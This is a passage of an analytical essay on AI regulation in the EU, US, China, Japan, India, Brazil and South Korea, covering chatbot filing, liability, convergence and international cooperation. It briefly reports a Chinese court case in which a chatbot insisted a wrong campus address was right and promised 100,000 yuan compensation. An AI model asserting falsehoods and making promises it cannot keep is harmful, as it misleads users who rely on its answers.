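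In practice, regulators have gone further than either text. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process. It reports that the ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality, but that regulators had added a second filing for public-facing generative AI. A company had to submit its safety self-assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions, then give officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the answers did not satisfy officials, the company adjusted the model and tried again.

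The technical requirements issued in February 2024 list more than 30 risks, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated them. The risks range from bias and leaked personal data to answers about China's political system and history.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many firms only had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argued that regulators treated registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, but they come from a handful of people who contradicted one another on details such as who starts the process.

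By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. By the end of February 2026, the total was 796 services, with another 481 applications registered, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies can clearly get approval, but the government publishes only successes, so the count doesn't show how many companies gave up or spent months making their models more cautious.

"Liability" is also an imprecise word for the duties that apply after release, because under the Interim Measures a provider answers mainly to regulators, who can order corrections or suspend the service. Compensation for victims is separate, and Chinese courts have limited it. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted the address was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claims in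 January 2026, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the court treated the chatbot as a service instead of a product, so the user had to show the company was at fault.

China's Supreme People's Court issued its first national guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, noting that the country still had no dedicated AI law. Under the guidance, a provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its system has generated infringing content, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports. People who deliberately induce a system to produce harmful content can also be liable.

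This is far from the full liability in the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, because under a fault rule a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. China's treatment of public chatbots would be more accurately described as "prior checks and continuing responsibility for content". For this kind of product, China's checks before release are stricter than the EU's, since an EU provider can launch a chatbot without showing it to anyone.

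### One company, two uses

Suppose a company operates and hires staff in the EU, the US and China. It has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations, offers it to the public as a chatbot, and uses it internally to score job applicants. The three documents, as they stood in March 2024, treat the two uses very differently.

| | Public chatbot | Internal screening of applicants |
|---|---|---|
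| EU: AI Act, approved by Parliament but not yet in force | Duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, plus the systemic-risk duties for the model | High-risk, with requirements and checks before use |
| US: 2023 order | No direct duty, and no report because the model is below 10^26 operations | No direct duty, only a request for guidance to federal contractors |
| China: Interim Measures | Security assessment, filing, content rules and labels | Not covered |

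Keeping the screening program in-house makes no difference in the EU, because a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as both its provider and its deployer. In China, however, keeping the program in-house exempts it from the Measures. The Measures might still help applicants a little, since the company must take steps against discrimination when it trains the model behind the chatbot. The company could avoid this duty for hiring by training a separate model.

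General laws already applied to automated screening of job applicants in the EU, the US and China. EU data protection law restricted fully automated decisions, and US civil rights law prohibited discriminatory hiring whether or not a computer was involved. China's Personal Information Protection Law required an impact assessment before automated decision-making and allowed people to refuse important decisions made only by a machine. New York City also required a yearly independent bias audit of many automated hiring tools.

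By late 2026 the chatbot faces more rules than before in the EU and China. The EU's duties for the model have applied since August 2025, and its duty to inform users since 2 August 2026. In China the company must also follow the newer labelling rules and display its model's name and filing number. The companion rules would apply only if the chatbot offered sustained emotional interaction. In the US, the revocation of the 2023 order doesn't affect the company, because the order never imposed a duty on it. California's SB 53 doesn't cover the model either, because the model is below the same threshold. The FTC could still investigate if the company made false promises about the chatbot's safety.

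The EU's requirements for the screening program are the most detailed, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Illinois's law is already in force, so an applicant in Chicago has a specific legal protection against biased hiring software that an applicant in Paris still lacks under the AI Act. US federal protection has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but have discriminatory effects, which leaves most such cases to the states and to applicants' own lawsuits. China's Interim Measures still don't cover the program, although the company may now have to put it through an ethics review.

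## Whether national rules are converging, and whether cooperation would help

National rules converge when they become more alike, and they fragment when they diverge so much that the same product faces unequal or conflicting demands in different countries. Governments can converge on values, definitions or binding duties, and agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

Comunale and Manera find plenty of agreement on values, with EU, US and Chinese documents all addressing ethics, bias and privacy. Yet they conclude that regulatory action is "diverging and uncoordinated". These findings are compatible because two governments can oppose discrimination while only one requires companies to test for it. Some of the agreement is also only in wording. European law would protect much of the criticism that China's rules aim to prevent as incitement to subversion.

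Definitions of AI have moved closer together. In November 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, revised its definition of an AI system to cover systems that generate content. The EU Act uses almost the same words, and Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, trace the Act's definition to the OECD's. Shared wording doesn't settle borderline cases, as the dispute over the Commission's guidelines shows. China's Interim Measures don't define AI.

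Binding duties differ the most, though some overlap has appeared since the survey. The EU, China, South Korea and India now require some form of notice or label for AI-generated content. The EU, California and South Korea put extra duties on developers of very large models. But California and South Korea set a higher threshold than the EU, at 10^26 training operations, so some models face these duties only in the EU.

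### Japan, India, Brazil and South Korea

The survey's shorter country descriptions have aged unevenly.

| Country | Survey, March 2024 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Largely deregulated, voluntary guidelines | Law promoting AI, passed in May 2025, without fines |
| India | Largely deregulated, no AI legislation under way | Voluntary guidelines from November 2025, binding labelling rules from February 2026 |
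| Brazil | Draft law similar to the EU Act | Senate approval in December 2024, no vote in the lower house by the end of 2025 |
| South Korea | No description | General AI law in force since 22 January 2026 |

The survey's July 2024 update described Japan and India as largely deregulated, with the wise qualification "for the time being". Japan still fits that description. Under its AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate serious cases but relies on guidance and publicity to change what companies do. India has no general AI law, but online platforms there must now label realistic synthetic images, audio and video.

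Brazil was already a weaker example when the survey was written. The survey's introduction says that an ex-ante approach "prevails" there, but Brazil's law was only a draft and imposed no duties.

South Korea's law is the clearest example of another country taking an approach similar to the EU's. It requires risk management, explanations and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that sells screening software in Seoul and Paris will therefore have similar duties in both cities but face much lower penalties in Seoul.

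### What governments have agreed internationally

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asks governments, and anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI, to follow five principles:

- inclusive growth and well-being;
- human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

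The OECD also recommends that governments invest in research, prepare workers for change and cooperate across borders. A May 2024 revision of its Recommendation added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects countries that sign up to it to do their best to follow it.

Comunale and Manera count 46 countries that have endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Saudi Arabia has since joined, one of ten adherents outside the OECD, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. The G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. By May 2023, governments in over 70 jurisdictions had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, according to the OECD's *Shaping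 a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. That count is weak evidence of convergence, because an initiative needs to serve only one principle to be included, so a privacy law and a programme to use AI for environmental protection both count.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, is voluntary and addresses companies and other developers directly. Its 11 actions include reducing risks throughout development, sharing information about incidents and helping users recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, a set of questions that organisations can answer to describe how they follow the code.

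The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, still counted 25 participating organisations on 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (OECD, 2026). The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but no Chinese company. These organisations pledged to report, which is much easier than meeting a standard.

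The first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration. This non-binding declaration commits governments, including those of the US and China, to support safety research and develop risk-based policies, but allows for different national approaches. At later summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), the focus gradually shifted from severe risks towards innovation and wider access to AI. The US and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement, which China and every EU member supported, according to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. The US and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, which was also voluntary.

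Other initiatives vary more in legal force. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it but gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can make binding rules. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, calls for respect for national sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries.

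Comunale and Manera judged that coordination had not changed the regulatory landscape. That is still true of the three main instruments, because a government or company can take part in each without changing its rules or products.

### The survey's argument for cooperation

Comunale and Manera don't set out their case formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Being first in AI may bring a country large gains.
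2. AI companies may locate where the rules are looser.
3. Governments therefore hold back from regulating.
4. Serious harm could cross borders too quickly for cooperation to begin afterwards.
5. So governments should cooperate more closely now.

Governments act as if being first matters, but there is little evidence that it does. The survey's most direct support is that an early lead in weapons could shift the balance of power between countries. Its main finding on the economy is that nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be. Crum points to DeepSeek, an efficient Chinese model, as a challenge to the advantages of scale, and argues that customers can switch models more easily than they can leave a social network. A country can also benefit from AI that others develop. This does not defeat the argument, because even a mistaken belief in first-mover gains could make governments hold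 back.

Comunale and Manera cite the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who in 2019 saw the potential for a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules to attract companies because other governments might do the same.

In an invented example, countries A and B compete for AI investment worth 20, and each decides whether to require safety tests. If both make the same choice, each gets 10. If only one requires tests, 6 of its 10 moves to the other. A country that doesn't require tests causes harm of 4 at home and 4 in the other country. The table gives A's result first.

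| | B requires tests | B requires none |
|---|---|---|
| A requires tests | 10 and 10 | 0 and 12 |
| A requires none | 12 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

A gains by dropping the tests whatever B does, and B gains by dropping them whatever A does. Each ends up with 2, although each could have had 10 if both had kept the tests. An enforceable agreement to require tests would solve the problem.

But suppose only 2 of the investment would move. Dropping the tests would then leave A with 8 instead of 10 if B requires them, and with 2 instead of 4 if B doesn't. Both countries would keep the tests without any agreement. A race begins only if the investment a country attracts is worth more than the extra harm it suffers at home.

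So the argument depends on how much regulation affects where AI companies choose to locate. The survey lists this among its knowledge gaps but relies on it a few pages later in its main takeaways.

### Do companies move?

A company can't avoid the EU AI Act by relocating, because the Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based. A developer that moved from Paris to Texas would have the same duties towards its European customers unless it left the European market. Relocating could help it avoid rules that depend on where development takes place, such as copyright limits on training or safety duties before release. A race to the bottom is therefore more plausible for those rules than for most of the AI Act.

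Some companies have withheld products from the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not allow individuals and companies based in the EU to use the models themselves, though they could still use products that contained them. Apple delayed its main AI features on iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing EU competition law, not the AI Act. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 but restored it within about a month, after addressing the data protection authority's demands. These cases show that regulation can delay products or keep them out of a market, but none involved moving development to a country with looser rules.

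Companies have also expanded in the EU since the Act passed. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. This is weak evidence against the race to the bottom, since a company can open sales offices in one country and train its models in another.

The survey also cites an experiment on how regulation affects the use of AI. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed managers at US businesses with at least 50 employees in August 2019. After excluding unsuitable and careless responses, they had 1,245 managers in healthcare, transport and retail. They randomly assigned each manager to read one of five texts:

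- a control text about AI strategy, bias and safety, with no mention of regulation;
- a description of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI;
- a description of how the manager's own industry regulator approached AI;
- a reminder that existing liability, labour and civil rights laws apply to AI;
- a description of California's new privacy law.

The managers then gave the number of business processes, from zero to ten or more, in which they would use AI the following year. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general law reduced the number by 0.55, or about 16%. The industry-specific texts had no statistically significant effect. The privacy law had a significant effect only after the researchers controlled for a full set of company and personal characteristics.

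The reminder about existing law reduced intended use at least as much as the proposed general law did. So part of the effect may come from simply thinking about legal risk, and a country would not necessarily avoid that effect by not passing an AI law. Regulation also affected adoption more among firms with revenue below $10 million, which supports the worry that general rules burden small companies more.

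Regulation also had benefits. Managers who read about it attached more importance to safety, and the general law raised the share of the AI budget for strategy by 3 percentage points, mostly at the expense of staff training and purchased AI packages. The total AI budget did not change significantly in the main analysis. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, reports the same trade-off between ethical concern and intended use.

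Random assignment makes the comparison between texts fairly credible, but the experiment measured intentions right after participants read a short text, not what companies later did. It also predates ChatGPT and concerns businesses that use AI. A retailer can use AI in fewer processes without moving abroad, so the 16% figure is not direct evidence for or against a race to the bottom.

### Do governments hold back?

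Some governments have loosened their AI rules. The US revoked its 2023 executive order, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. Crum reports that pressure from the US government, European companies and some European politicians led the Commission to consider a pause in 2025. But late technical standards also explain much of the EU's delay, and other governments have added rules. South Korea's law took effect, California imposed duties on the largest developers, and China introduced labels and rules for AI companions. In a race to the bottom, we would expect these governments to loosen their rules too.

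The warning about late cooperation is more persuasive, though only for some harms. Comunale and Manera describe lax regulation as a gamble, because governments can adapt in time if risks stay local, but cooperation will come too late if "sweeping, cross-border perils" appear. They don't estimate how likely such perils are. Biased hiring software mostly harms applicants where employers use it, and a national regulator can deal with it. But a model that helps criminals attack hospital computers could cause damage in dozens of countries within days. Officials would need to know whom to call abroad and how to share technical evidence, which is hard to arrange during an attack. Countries can prepare for this without adopting the same rules on hiring.

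### Convergence without an agreement

Rules might also spread through trade. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that wants access to the EU's large market may follow EU rules everywhere because separate versions of its product would cost more, and other governments may copy the rules. Apple and Google applied the standards of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, worldwide, and the law also inspired laws in California and Brazil.

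In AI, the case is strongest for general-purpose models. Training one is very expensive, so a developer has good reason to sell the same model everywhere, and the testing and documentation it does for the EU will benefit users elsewhere. There are early signs of this. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that companies emphasised EU legislation in their Hiroshima reports as an influence on how they govern AI. South Korea's law and Brazil's bill also resemble the EU Act. If this continues, much of the convergence that the survey recommends could happen without a treaty.

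Crum doubts that it will. He argues that companies can adapt AI applications to each market more easily than they can split up an internet platform, and that the AI market will probably be more fragmented. Meta's and Apple's decisions to treat the EU separately give his first point some support. Crum adds that the Act is hard to copy because it sets out procedures and leaves many standards for later. His argument works better for applications than for models. A company can easily sell different screening software in Paris and Chicago, but is much less likely to train a separate large model for each.

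Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad goals, choose their own methods, watch one another's results and copy what works. This makes variety useful, especially when nobody knows which rules are best. For example, officials could compare whether companies comply equally well under South Korea's small fines and the EU's large ones. A single global rule adopted too early would prevent that comparison and might spread a mistake everywhere.

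This kind of learning requires comparable information, which governments mostly lack. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD's analysis of 20 organisations' Hiroshima reports, found that the organisations identified and evaluated risks in diverse ways. According to Hersey, the reports varied so much partly because the reporting tool was unstructured. The 2026 version may help, but it still relies on companies' own accounts. Experimentation also works badly when one country's failed experiment does serious damage in others.

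Differing aims are a harder obstacle to cooperation. Citing Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the survey notes that governments may disagree about what benefits society. In the invented example, suppose B's government doesn't regard the damage as harm. It then gets 10 whether both countries require tests or neither does, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. If A wants one, it has to offer B something in return, such as access to its market.

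This makes a general agreement on AI rules unlikely, particularly one that covers political content. Governments with different values can still share evidence, because each can draw its own conclusions from it. Gundani (2025) reports in *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* that Singapore's President Tharman Shanmugaratnam proposed a scientific body for AI safety, modelled on the UN's climate panel, at the IMF's 2025 annual meetings. Tharman also called for the US and China to share safety standards, which would be harder to agree on. The most promising subjects for such standards are dangers that both governments want to prevent, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals.
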